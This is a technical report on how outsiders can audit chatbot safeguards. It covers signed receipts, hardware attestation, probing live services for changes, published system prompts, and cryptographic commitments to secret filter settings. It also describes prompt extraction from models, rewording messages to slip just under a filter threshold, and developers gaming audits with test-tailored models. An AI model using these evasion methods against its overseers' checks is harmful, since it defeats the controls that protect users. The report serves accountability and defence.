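RuntimeGuard-AI V2 also computes the policy's hash from the same text it uses to make the decision, so another program can't attach the new policy's name to a decision made under the old one. After a restart, it checks the records for corruption and gaps in their numbering, which takes just under a second for 100,000 records.

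An auditor can therefore rely on a "durable=true" receipt as evidence that the program stored this decision, under this policy, before anyone received the answer. That assumes the disk works as documented and the auditor got the verification key from an independent source. The receipt doesn't prove which model ran, because the prototype doesn't verify the model name, user identity or time that other software gives it. It also has no record of requests that bypass it. Whoever holds the signing key can keep two different histories.

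One researcher produced the evidence on one machine, using a single policy that looks for text patterns, so a real filter may behave differently. Beshane discloses that the released prototype of RuntimeGuard-AI didn't reproduce the performance reported in an earlier paper, and rebuilt the system for that reason. The new figures are more believable because Beshane kept hashes of the code and raw results.

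### Remote attestation

A company that wanted to deceive an auditor could replace the recording program with one that signs false records. Remote attestation makes this harder because the evidence comes from the hardware. It depends on a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a processor that the Atlas researchers used for their training records. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describe the same basic procedure:

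1. When the protected software starts, the hardware hashes it. This hash is the measurement.
2. The auditor sends a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The hardware signs the measurement and the random number with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The auditor checks the signature, the number and whether the measurement matches the software that the company promised to run.

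The random number stops the company from replaying last month's answer. If the hardware has no flaw, even an administrator with full control of the computer can't read or change the protected software. But attestation "proves code identity, not benignity", according to *The Proxy Knows Too Much*. The auditor needs the source code and a reproducible build to know what a measurement represents.

If the threshold is part of the software image, changing it from 0.70 to 0.90 changes the measurement, and the auditor can detect it. If the software fetches the threshold from a feature-flag service after it starts, the measurement is the same for both values. To address this, the measured software could reject any settings bundle without a valid approval and log receipt, and the auditor could read the code to confirm that it does. Or the software could include the bundle's hash in the signed statement,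 since the hardware lets protected software add a few bytes of its own. The auditor would then get the hash, b3f6..., under the manufacturer's signature and could trace it to A's commit.

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes something close to this second approach. Its attestation would combine the time with hashes of the model, serving code, sampling settings and active policies, including filtering policies. The service would also sign each policy change and record it in a tamper-evident log. So far this is only a proposal.

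Confidential computing hardware doesn't by itself ensure that a service runs the recorded configuration. The most basic level of use in the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) protects data in memory but doesn't include attestation. The consortium warns that software at this level is still open to configuration drift, because nothing checks the software before it receives sensitive data.

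### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has run a large system of this kind since 2024. When an iPhone needs a bigger model than it can run itself, it sends the request to Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers designed so that even Apple's staff can't read users' data. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes the measurements of all the code on these servers in a transparency log. Before sending a request, the phone checks that a server's attested measurement matches an entry in the log, and it encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it.

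This design improves on an annual audit because the user's own device checks the server for every request and sends no data to a server with unlisted software. Apple also promises to publish the software images within 90 days of logging them, so that researchers can inspect what the measurements stand for. Staff can't add code to a running server, and the servers have no remote command line.

The server's attestation doesn't cover the contents of the encrypted request, where Apple's phones put the prompt, the choice of model and the settings for generating a reply. If Apple instead built a safety instruction into the signed software, changing it would produce a new measurement, and phones would reject the server until Apple had logged that measurement.

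Prompts could also arrive by a third route. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents, captured a 2026 contents list for Apple's security guide. The list includes "runtime-configurable properties and cloud-distributed assets", which control how a server behaves after it starts. Attestation would cover a prompt loaded this way only if the server added the prompt's hash to it, or if the measured code refused every prompt that wasn't in the log. Apple's original promise to publish measurements refers to code, so an auditor shouldn't assume that it extends to a prompt loaded later. Apple designed the system to keep users' data private, and the wording of a prompt matters much less for that purpose.

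In 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with NVIDIA graphics chips and Intel processors. For the parts that could leak users' data, the attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so one company's compromised key wouldn't be enough to fake it. The extension is also some evidence that attestation can work for large models on ordinary AI hardware.

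Most AI services still don't offer it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI in use, found that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such protection for their models. Google and Amazon sell the underlying technology, but their main AI services, Vertex AI and Bedrock, don't provide it to customers who call a model. *Beyond Training* rates the method as "near-term" and estimates that companies could comply with a legal requirement within two or three years.

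Two papers offer weaker substitutes. *AEX* (2026) proposes that an AI service sign a statement linking each request to its reply, which would expose a middleman who rewrites either one. *AEX* states that this signature doesn't prove the absence of hidden prompts or policy systems. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes running safety tests inside protected hardware, so that a developer can't submit one model and publish results for another. An auditor could use this method to confirm how a model behaved in the test, but would need separate evidence about the prompt and filters that customers get.

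### Tests that use only the replies

Outsiders without access to a company's servers can still send the same questions repeatedly and look for changes in the answers. These changes are hard to interpret because a language model normally varies its wording, and even its internal probabilities fluctuate slightly depending on the hardware and the other requests it is processing.

One method of detecting a changed model uses the log probabilities that some services return for the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" ten times, averaged the log probabilities for each token and compared them with an earlier set of ten. Their test reached an AUC of 0.915 on 290 altered models. AUC is the chance that the test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing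 and 1 is perfect. Checking every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, but only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI providers, returned the necessary data.

A second method needs only the text of a model's replies. At the lowest setting for randomness, a model nearly always begins its reply to a given prompt with the same token. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and a tiny change to the model can break the tie. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues search for such prompts, record 50 replies to each, and later compare them with three new ones. With five prompts, the method detected changes with an AUC of 0.9. Over 23 days, they found eight lasting changes among 53 live services. One matched a public notice from Together AI, a hosting company, which had started redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

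Both teams mention Grok's altered prompts as a reason for their work, but their controlled tests covered retraining, deleted weights and added noise, not edits to a system prompt. They also tested APIs, whereas the three Grok incidents affected the bot on X, so an hourly test of xAI's API would probably have missed all three.

Partial changes are harder to detect, and *API-TAIL* deals with them directly. The auditor runs the advertised model on a separate computer and calculates how surprising each reply from the live service would be if that model had written it:

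z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / √(total variance)

After adjusting for the service's randomness setting, the auditor counts the replies with z above 3. The test raises an alarm if the count exceeds a limit, set between five and eight out of 200. Mei and colleagues tried this in simulated audits. They mixed real replies from a substitute model with replies they generated themselves using the advertised model, so that the substitute supplied about 10% of the total. With 200 requests, the test detected the main substitutes in 33% to 100% of audits, depending on the model and the length of the replies. It wrongly flagged services that used only the advertised model in at most 6.9% of audits. With 400 requests, the lowest of those detection rates rose to 62%.

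When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, the test caught it in at most 7% of audits with long replies. The auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, which rules out closed models such as Claude.

For prompts, the results are ambiguous. The test is designed to ignore default system prompts, which it treats as legitimate. Yet in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% of those with long ones, it flagged a service that openly adds its own prompt. Another service that adds a prompt was flagged in only 0.4% of audits with short replies and about half of those with long ones, though it also differed in other ways. A flag could therefore mean a new prompt or a new model, and no flag is weak evidence that the prompt hasn't changed.

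Tests of refusals are more relevant to an auditor of safeguards. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly ran 3,121 Wikipedia articles through OpenAI's moderation classifier and asked models to reproduce them. The systems refused or flagged between 1.2% and 3.9% of the articles. The researchers found unannounced changes. In August 2025, for example, GPT-4.1's refusals of texts about Israel rose sharply, but they couldn't determine whether a new prompt, filter or model had caused the rise.

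The classifier returns scores as well as verdicts, so anyone who keeps old results can check whether the same text still gets the same score. This would reveal an update to the classifier, but not that a company using it had raised its own threshold from 0.70 to 0.90, because the company's software applies the threshold. Encyclopedia articles would also be poor test material for the threshold change, since few would score between 0.70 and 0.90.

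### Could an outsider have caught the 10% trial?

An auditor who sends messages that score about 0.82, which only the old threshold blocks, has a much better chance. If the share of requests handled with the new threshold is p, the chance that at least one of n test messages gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Situation | Share with 0.90 | Messages needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Full release, Monday 16:00 onwards | 100% | 1 |
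| Monday's trial | 10% | 29 |
| One stale server out of 40 | 2.5% | 119 |

Twenty-nine is far fewer than the 200 requests *API-TAIL* uses, because these messages target one known setting. The calculation assumes that the service assigns each request at random. If it assigns whole accounts, 29 messages from the same account are no better than one, so the auditor would need 29 accounts.

The timing of tests matters as much as their number. A test every morning at 09:00 would miss the trial and find only the full release on Tuesday. Five test messages an hour would total 30 over the six-hour trial, with a 96% chance that at least one would reach the configuration on trial.

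The auditor also needs suitable messages, and can score them beforehand if the company uses a public classifier such as OpenAI's. If the classifier is private, the auditor could send messages ranging from mild to severe and note where the blocking starts. A later shift in that point would show that something had changed, but the cause could be either a new threshold or an updated classifier. The model might also refuse a message that the filter let through, but the filter's preset refusal is usually easy to tell apart from the model's own.

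A dishonest company could recognise the tests and treat them differently. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists this among the ways to defeat an audit, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends questions that look like ordinary traffic. Thirty similar messages about self-harm from new accounts would stand out, so the auditor should vary the wording and spread them out.

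The tests are more useful if the auditor later compares the results with the company's own records. Suppose a message with a score of 0.82 got through at 11:04 on Monday. The company's log should record the message and a threshold above 0.82. If the log shows a threshold of 0.70 and "mode = block", or has no record of the message, it is wrong. A company that doesn't know which messages came from the auditor can't falsify its records without risking such a contradiction.

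## What can outsiders learn from published prompts and changelogs?

Few users can see a chatbot developer's logs or have time to test its service, so they rely on what the developer publishes. This may be a system prompt, which is text the model receives, so a new one affects users as soon as it goes live. It may instead be a statement of intended behaviour, which the developer can revise without changing anything on its servers, so a revision may not affect users for months.

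### Anthropic's system prompts

Anthropic released the Claude 3 prompt in March 2024 as a one-off, according to the Future of Life Institute, and has published its chat prompts regularly since August 2024. Each entry has a date and the full text of the prompt. The entries used to share one page, where Anthropic marked changes between versions in bold, but each model now has its own page.

Readers can compare published versions of a prompt themselves. In September 2026, Willison compared the prompt for Fable 5 with that of its successor, Fable 5.1. The new prompt bans Claude from reproducing song lyrics. It also drops the rules against thanking people just for reaching out and against asking them to keep talking. Those rules appeared in the old prompt alongside a statement about not fostering over-reliance on Claude, so dropping them looks like removing a safeguard.

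But the rules on over-reliance may still apply. The old prompt also told Claude to warn an abusive user once before ending the conversation with a special tool, which the new prompt doesn't mention. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, it described detailed rules for using it and attributed them to a separate block of instructions, which Anthropic adds when certain features are on. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but Fable 5.1 probably didn't invent the tool. The rules on over-reliance could also have moved to another block, or Anthropic may have trained the new model to follow them without being told.

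Anthropic gives no reasons for its edits, so readers have to guess. Willison (2026) noticed in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic had dropped a rule against the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", presumably because the new model no longer overused them. The rule was back by September in the prompt for Fable 5.1, so either that guess was wrong or the habit had returned.

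The published prompts cover Claude's web, desktop and mobile chats, but not Claude Code or Cowork, Anthropic's tools for programming and office work. Anthropic states that the updates don't apply to its API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Willison (2025) reported in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that Anthropic had left out the descriptions of the model's tools, which he knew from a leak. They were still missing in April 2026, when he asked Claude to list its tools and it named 23.

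Published prompts can also leave out safety text. Anthropic's Russian-language page *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) includes a prompt that names six reminders and warnings the company may send to Claude when a classifier fires or another condition is met. The prompt doesn't give their wording or the score at which the classifier fires. If Anthropic raised such a threshold from 0.70 to 0.90, the published prompt would not change.

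### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a long statement of how it intends the models behind ChatGPT and its API to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as "an interface, not an implementation". The company writes the spec mainly for people rather than models, and usually aims to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead. It acknowledges that its live models don't fully match the spec.

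Sometimes a model changes before the published Model Spec does. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October 2025 to recognise distress better. On 27 October it extended the Spec's section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. A lawyer couldn't learn from either version of the Spec what ChatGPT's instructions were on 15 October.

The Spec has a good revision history. Each version has a date and its own web address, as the October 2025 version does (OpenAI, 2025), and OpenAI's GitHub repository keeps every version released since 12 February 2025. Readers can compare the wording of different versions and read a summary of each revision. The largest recent revision, on 29 October 2026, reorganised the guidance around five values. OpenAI explained its reasons in a blog post, according to the release notes copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI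 Models Updates & Release Notes*.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final text. OpenAI lists the departments that take part, such as safety and legal, but doesn't name the people who approved a particular revision.

In the Spec, OpenAI promises never to use system messages in products such as ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. A rule like Grok's, to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, would presumably break this promise. But outsiders can't check whether OpenAI keeps it, because the company doesn't publish ChatGPT's system prompts. When it announced a "Personality System Prompt Update" for GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026, it described the intended effect (more conversational replies) but didn't give the old or new text.

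Other release notes come closer to a proper change record. In February 2026, OpenAI said that an update on 10 January had unintentionally reduced how long GPT-5.2 could think in "Extended" mode, and that it had restored the earlier level. In June 2025, it withdrew a version of o4-mini that was less than a week old because its monitoring tools had detected more content flags. Both notes give a date and a cause, but neither gives the values of any settings or names the person who made the decision.

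| | Anthropic's chat prompts | OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's release notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of text | Instructions the model receives | Intended behaviour | Summaries of changes |
| Old and new text | Yes, for the core prompt | Yes | No |
| Dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons | No | Often | Sometimes |
| Names or roles | No | Departments only | No |
| Approval | No | General process only | No |
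| Products | Claude's chat apps | Models in ChatGPT and the API | Mostly ChatGPT, some API |

OpenAI publishes the code for Codex, its coding tool, so Willison could quote its instruction not to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are relevant, and link to the exact line in a particular commit. Researchers can also look up that file's commit history, which nobody outside the company can do for ChatGPT's prompt.

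### Google, Meta and the EU's Model Report

In the second 2025 edition of its indicator, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies and gave credit for system prompt transparency only to Anthropic and xAI. It found no such transparency for the leading systems of Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. According to the summer edition, Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai (then Zhipu) release model weights, so anyone who hosts one of those models can choose its prompt, but the companies disclosed nothing about the prompts in their own hosted services. Google documents the default filter settings for developers who use Gemini, but a user of the Gemini app can learn very little from this.

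The indicator measures what companies publish and doesn't test whether that text matches what they run. Its dates also need checking, since both editions place Grok's first incident in February 2024, a year too early.

European regulators can see more than the public. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it promise to write a Model Report for each model it covers. Under Measure 7.1, the report must include the system prompt and describe the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. The report goes to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, so a company can comply without showing its prompt to anyone else.

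Measure 7.1 refers to "the system prompt", as if each model had only one. Anthropic uses several versions of its core prompt, and a company in that position could read the measure as requiring only one of them. The measure also doesn't mention filter thresholds.

### Willison's Git timeline

In April 2026, Willison (2026) described the first version of his back-dated Git repository in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*. The repository makes comparing long prompts much quicker than doing it by eye. A reader can see in seconds that the prompt for Opus 4.7 has a much longer section on child safety than the one for Opus 4.6, and that it mentions disordered eating by name for the first time.

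Git's "blame" command normally shows who last changed each line of a file and when. In this repository it can't identify anyone at Anthropic, and it shows only what Willison calls "fake commit dates", taken from Anthropic's page. The timeline is useful for finding changes, but it isn't evidence of when Anthropic made them, because it would repeat the error if Anthropic had misdated an entry or quietly rewritten an old one before April.

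Later edits are easier to date. Willison's newer version, from September, checks Anthropic's pages once a day, so its logs could show when a new edit appeared to within about a day, whatever date Anthropic gave it.

Other trackers offer similar evidence. Releasebot shows both the date on each OpenAI release note and the date it first detected the note. The note about October's Model Spec revision is dated 29 October, but Releasebot first detected it on 6 November, although it detected another OpenAI note from 29 October the day it was dated. OpenAI may have posted the revision note late, or Releasebot may have missed it at first. ConductAtlas (2026) keeps timestamped copies of web pages with their hashes. These show that links to several safety documents disappeared from an OpenAI page between 19 August and 5 September, though a new "Load more" button may have hidden them.

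### Prompts extracted from the models

People also obtain prompts by getting a model to write them out. Ásgeir Thor Johnson collects these prompts in a public archive on GitHub. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) is based on Johnson's copy, even though Anthropic publishes an official one.

Extracted prompts can reveal what the official versions leave out. Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, an anonymous comparison of two extracts, includes a section labeled "search_first" that tells Claude to search the web before answering any factual question about the present. elvec1o's *Claude Opus 4.7* shows a section with the same label in another model's prompt. Anthropic's official pages for Fable 5 and Opus 4.7 don't include this section.

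The extracts are probably genuine all the same. The official Fable 5 prompt includes an instruction for Claude to suggest turning on web search, which would make no sense if search were already on. This fits Anthropic's statement that it doesn't publish the prompt versions used in chats with web search. An apparently earlier copy of Anthropic's index page lacks that statement, so its readers could easily have assumed the published prompt was the only one.

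It is hard to prove that any particular extract is accurate. Johnson, the archivist, told Breunig (*Claude's System Prompt*, 2025) that there were "various complications" in getting Claude to write out its prompt, and that he had tried to make many of the files more readable. A difference from the official text might therefore come from his editing.

Repeating an extraction helps outsiders judge whether the resulting prompt is real. In *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Willison recounts trying several ways of extracting the prompt for ChatGPT's study mode and getting the same text each time. A model that was making up the text would probably have varied it. He had less evidence about a hidden prompt that somebody extracted from GPT-5's API. That prompt set the model's "oververbosity" to 3 out of 10, and when he asked the model for its setting, it answered about 3. He suspects that the leaked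 text is accurate but couldn't confirm it.

Agreement with an official prompt can also mislead. In July 2025, a user extracted what looked like the system prompt of xAI's Grok 4 Heavy. Willison pointed out that the model might have searched the web and found the prompt for ordinary Grok 4. If so, the extracted text would match a published prompt only because the model had copied it.

Archives of Claude Code's prompts are easier to check, because they refer to numbered releases that anyone can download. Somebody who doubts an entry can look for the text in the same release, but this doesn't work for a chat service, whose prompt stays on the company's servers. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* covers version 2.1.186, from 22 June 2026, and had grown to 515 prompts that month. marckrenn's *claude-code-changelog* (2025) also tracks feature flags.

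### The arguments over publication

The best argument for publication is that outsiders can see what a developer tells its model to say, including about the developer itself. Willison (2026) quotes a passage in the Opus 5 prompt about Anthropic suspending access to two models in June 2026 to comply with US export controls. It tells Claude to confirm the suspension accurately if asked and to keep its opinions on the export controls to itself. Critics who dislike this wording can quote it. Publication also helps users tell a fault from a deliberate choice, which is one of OpenAI's reasons for publishing the Spec.

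Trade secrecy seems the weakest objection. When Anthropic began publishing its prompts in 2024, Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* reported that people often thought of prompts as a chatbot's "secret sauce". But competitors can read extracted prompts for free, and Anthropic has kept publishing its own for more than two years. The objection is more convincing for classifiers and routing rules, which nobody can extract by asking the chatbot.

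A more serious problem is that published material can look complete when it isn't. Ted Sanders of OpenAI said that the company had long wanted to publish notes on how its models differ but didn't want to give "false confidence with a shallow story" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Full texts can also give false confidence, as the missing rules for ending conversations show. The obvious remedy is to label the gaps, as Anthropic now does for web search. This is much easier than publishing everything.

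The hardest objection to publishing prompts is that it helps people evade the rules. Under the child safety rules in the Fable 5 prompt, Claude must not explain which cues led to a refusal, since "narrating the boundary teaches how to reframe around it". By the same reasoning, Anthropic shouldn't publish the exact wording of its warnings or the score at which a classifier fires. It publishes the general rule and keeps the details private, which seems a sensible compromise, because general rules give an attacker less to work with. The rule against explaining refusals, for example, doesn't reveal what triggers them. An attacker who knew that a filter acts at 0.70 could keep rewording a message until it scored 0.69. A company can also publish a cryptographic commitment to the hidden details, so that an auditor can later check that nobody has swapped them.

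## Can a developer commit publicly to safeguards that must stay secret?

A developer can publish a cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes a secret without revealing it. It works like a sealed envelope that the company hands over on Monday and opens in front of an auditor in December. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives the two properties that a commitment needs:

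- hiding: the commitment reveals nothing about the secret
- binding: nobody can open it to a different secret later.

The simplest construction uses a hash. The company picks a long random value r, hashes it together with the configuration and publishes the result:

c = H( r, configuration )

To open the commitment, the company gives the auditor r and the configuration. The auditor hashes them and compares the result with c. If the company has changed 0.90 to 0.70 in the meantime, the two won't match. To cheat, the company would need two inputs with the same hash, so SHA-256 is suitable but SHA-1 isn't.

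### Why a plain hash gives the threshold away

A threshold between 0 and 1 with two decimals has only 101 possible values. Suppose the company leaves out r and publishes the hash of the text "self-harm threshold 0.90". An outsider who guesses the wording can hash all 101 versions in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. The hash still binds the company to the threshold but no longer hides it. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective disclosure mechanics* warns that anyone can likewise uncover a hashed age by trying every number from 18 to 100.

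Hashing a whole file of thresholds is safer, but someone who knows most of the values may still be able to work out the rest. A file with 13 thresholds, each with 100 possible values, has about 10²⁶ possible versions, far too many for an ordinary computer to try. But a former employee who knows the old file and suspects that only one threshold has changed has only 13 × 100 = 1,300 versions to try. The list of file hashes in the company's settings bundle has the same weakness, so the company shouldn't publish it.

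If r is a random 256-bit value, the outsider would also have to guess r, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take more than 10⁵⁷ years. The auditor, who receives r, needs to compute only one hash.

The company must choose a new r for each commitment. In the invented example, the threshold was 0.70 on Sunday, 0.90 on Tuesday and 0.70 again on Thursday. If the company reused r, Thursday's commitment would match Sunday's, and anyone could see that the company had returned to the old threshold. An auditor who learned r while checking Sunday's value could also work out Tuesday's by trying all 101 possible values. RFC 9901, an IETF standard published in November 2025, covers signed records whose holders reveal some fields and withhold others. It requires a new random value for each field and recommends at least 128 bits.

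### A separate commitment for each setting

If the company makes one commitment to its whole configuration, it has to show the auditor everything or nothing. It can avoid this by committing to each setting separately, as in this list with invented and shortened hashes:

```
service:         company chat app
in force from:   7 September 2026, 16:00 UTC
commitments:     58d2...  a90f...  3e7b...  c614...
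```

The first hash is H( r₁, "self-harm threshold", 0.90 ). The second covers the moderation rules and the third the system prompt, each with its own random value. To show the auditor the threshold, the company reveals r₁, the name and the number. The auditor checks them against 58d2... and learns nothing about the moderation rules. The hash must include the setting's name, or the company could reveal its threshold for violence and present it as the one for self-harm.

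The fourth hash is a decoy made from random data. The IETF recommends decoys when the number of fields could reveal information. If the company adds a filter against a new trick for evading its rules, it can replace the decoy with the filter's hash, so that attackers don't learn of the filter from the appearance of a fifth hash. However, a company could claim that an embarrassing commitment was a decoy, so it should keep the random data behind each decoy to prove which hashes were decoys.

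The service and date stay readable so the auditor knows what the list covers. Without them, the company could publish one commitment to 0.70 and another to 0.90, then open whichever suited it. The auditor should accept only one list for each service and period, and the company should enter each list in a witnessed log.

### Opening a commitment later, or to a third party

Many secrets only need to be kept for a while. Once the company has retired a moderation rule, it can publish the rule with its random value, and anyone can check that this was the rule it committed to. Apple likewise logs its Private Cloud Compute software before releasing it.

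The delay should run from the day a setting goes out of use. This is awkward for thresholds, because an old value can return to use. The 0.70 threshold went out of use on Monday and returned on Wednesday, so publishing Sunday's threshold in October would reveal the live one. The company could open that commitment to the auditor alone and publish the value later.

The developer could also deposit the settings and their random values with a third party, such as a law firm or a regulator. This protects the auditor if the developer later loses the values or refuses to reveal them. The third party should check the deposit against the published commitments on the day it arrives, or it might store the wrong file for years.

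A cautious company might prefer to deposit only the random values and keep the settings to itself. Depositing r for a threshold reveals the number, because the third party can use r to test all 101 possibilities. With a system prompt of several thousand words, r alone would be useless if the company deleted the text. The third party therefore needs both the random values and the settings, and the company has to trust it with secrets. The company could reduce the risk of a leak by splitting the deposit among three holders, so that any two can rebuild it but none can read it alone.

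### What can go wrong

Even if a setting stays hidden, a new commitment can reveal when it changed. If attackers share a new trick at noon and a new commitment appears at one, they can guess that the company has responded. The company could hide the timing by publishing a new list of commitments every hour, whether or not anything has changed, because fresh random values make the commitments to unchanged settings look new. But an hourly list that covers only current settings would miss a threshold that someone raised at 10:05 and lowered at 10:55. Each list should therefore include a commitment to all the changes since the last one.

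If the company loses r, nobody can open the commitment, and the auditor can't tell an accident from a cover-up. In US federal courts, a judge may presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if that party meant to keep it from the other side, so a company could plead carelessness. An audit contract can set a stricter rule, under which every unopened commitment counts as a failed check.

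A bigger limitation is that the company can commit to 0.70 but run 0.90, and every hash will still match. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) aims to let users detect a skipped or misconfigured filter by checking that a reply passed through the filter the developer declared. However, its design keeps the AI agent private and the filter public, so it doesn't suit a company that wants to hide its filter.

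A developer can also commit to a bad setting. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed this with whole models in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. They played a dishonest developer who knew the auditor's test data in advance and designed the training data around it. The resulting model scored over 99% on the audit and less than 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Commitments and valid proofs didn't help, because the developer was using the same model that had passed. They also reviewed nine published audit schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable.

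The proposed remedy is to test with data that is independent of the model. For a filter, the company should commit to its rules before it sees the auditor's messages. Otherwise it could write rules that block those messages and little else.

### Proving that a threshold stays below a ceiling

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a regulator caps self-harm thresholds at 0.80. A company with a threshold of 0.70 could prove that it complies without disclosing the number.

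This is easier with a commitment that allows arithmetic than with a hash. One well-known kind, the Pedersen commitment, uses two fixed public values, g and h, in a number system where raising a value to a power is easy but working backwards is impractical. The company writes the threshold in hundredths, so that t = 70, and publishes

C = gᵗ hʳ

Anyone can now divide g⁸⁰ by C. The result is

g⁸⁰⁻ᵗ h⁻ʳ

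which is a commitment to 80 − t, the distance below the ceiling. The company then has to show that this distance isn't negative. It commits separately to seven binary digits, proves that each is 0 or 1, and proves that together they make up the distance. For t = 70 the distance is 10, or 0001010 in binary. For t = 90 it would be −10, which in this number system wraps round to an enormous number that can't fit in seven digits. The company therefore couldn't produce a valid proof for 0.90.

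The binding property depends on nobody knowing which power of g equals h. A company that knew this exponent could open C to any threshold it liked, so it mustn't be allowed to choose h in secret.

A proof about one small number should take very little computation, but it leaves a lot out. Monday's trial used two thresholds, and the company would need a proof for each. The ceiling also means little if the company swaps the classifier for one that gives lower scores or sets the filter to log-only mode, so it would have to commit to the classifier's version and the filter's mode as well.

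### The cost of proving what ran

In principle, a company could also prove that a particular reply came from the model it had committed to. This takes far more computation, because the proof has to cover the model's whole calculation. According to *zkComposer* (2026), the delay severely degrades the user experience of any service that relies on such proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights. The paper's own method takes only milliseconds, but its proofs are about 3.4 MB, compared with 183 kB for zkLLM, and include some of the model's weights.

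Proof costs are falling quickly. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for 6.4 cents. Producing a proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model. Solberg intends the system for open models and for checkers, such as auditors, who can handle proofs of more than 100 MB.

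Anthropic's FlashProve system hides the weights. According to Solberg, it handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters and proves about 111 tokens a second on one chip, in batches. By default, though, each proof checks only one token, and it doesn't check the random choices a chatbot normally makes when picking the next word.

These systems prove what a language model did, but an auditor of the self-harm filter wants to know how the filter treated a message. The company would have to prove that the committed classifier scored the message 0.82 and that the filter compared this score with the committed threshold. Filters often use much smaller models than chatbots do, so the proof should take less computation. The company could also commit to the day's records, let the auditor pick 100 at random, and prove only those decisions.

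### The nearest precedents

No AI developer appears to have published commitments to its secret prompts or filter thresholds, and the EU's confidential Model Reports don't give the public anything to check later.

Researchers have proposed similar schemes. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* describes a way for a government to prove that its secret records follow secret rules, without being able to back-date them. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) has a provider publish hashes of its prompt template and privacy settings before an audit period begins. Neither hash includes a random value. That is safe for the template, which the paper treats as publishable, but a company that hashed a secret threshold the same way would reveal the number.

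The closest working example from an AI developer is Anthropic's disclosure of software flaws. Anthropic uses Claude to find security holes in open-source programs, publishes a hash of each finding, and gives the maintainers time to fix the flaw before it publishes the details. Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 of these hashes on 2 November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how the details come out in stages. At first, readers see only the hash and a date. After Anthropic has reported the flaw, they also see its severity. Once the waiting period ends, they can download the full text and check it against the hash. If an outside firm has since changed the severity rating, the page shows both the original and the new one.

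Three features of this ledger would need to change before a company used it for safeguards. First, the date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hash, so a company would need an independent timestamp. Second, the fields that Anthropic lists don't include a random value. A long technical description probably makes a finding too hard to guess, but a threshold may be short enough to guess. Third, if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the hash stays on the list and the text stays secret. This is reasonable for a mistaken bug report, but a company could use the same rule to hide an embarrassing threshold.

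Apple (2021) planned something closer to a secret filter. Before uploading photos to iCloud, its phones would have compared them with an encrypted list of known child abuse images. For each version of its operating system, Apple intended to publish a hash of the encrypted list and the number of matches needed before it could examine an account, initially 30. Users could have compared the published hash with the one on their own phone to check that they had the same list as everyone else. An auditor visiting Apple could have checked that every entry came from at least two child safety organisations in different jurisdictions, without seeing the images. A chatbot's users couldn't compare hashes this way, because its filter runs on the company's servers.

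## Can an external auditor reconstruct who changed a safeguard, when, and with whose approval?

Suppose at 11:04 UTC on Monday 7 September 2026, a user of the invented chat service wrote about self-harm and got a harmful reply. The user saved the chat and complained in November. An external auditor wants to know why the filter let the message through. In the easiest case, the company signs its commits and approvals, packs its settings into bundles, keeps a witnessed log and stores a record of every request.

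### From the reply back to the approval

The auditor starts with the request record for 11:04:32 and works backwards.

| Step | Evidence | What it proves | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
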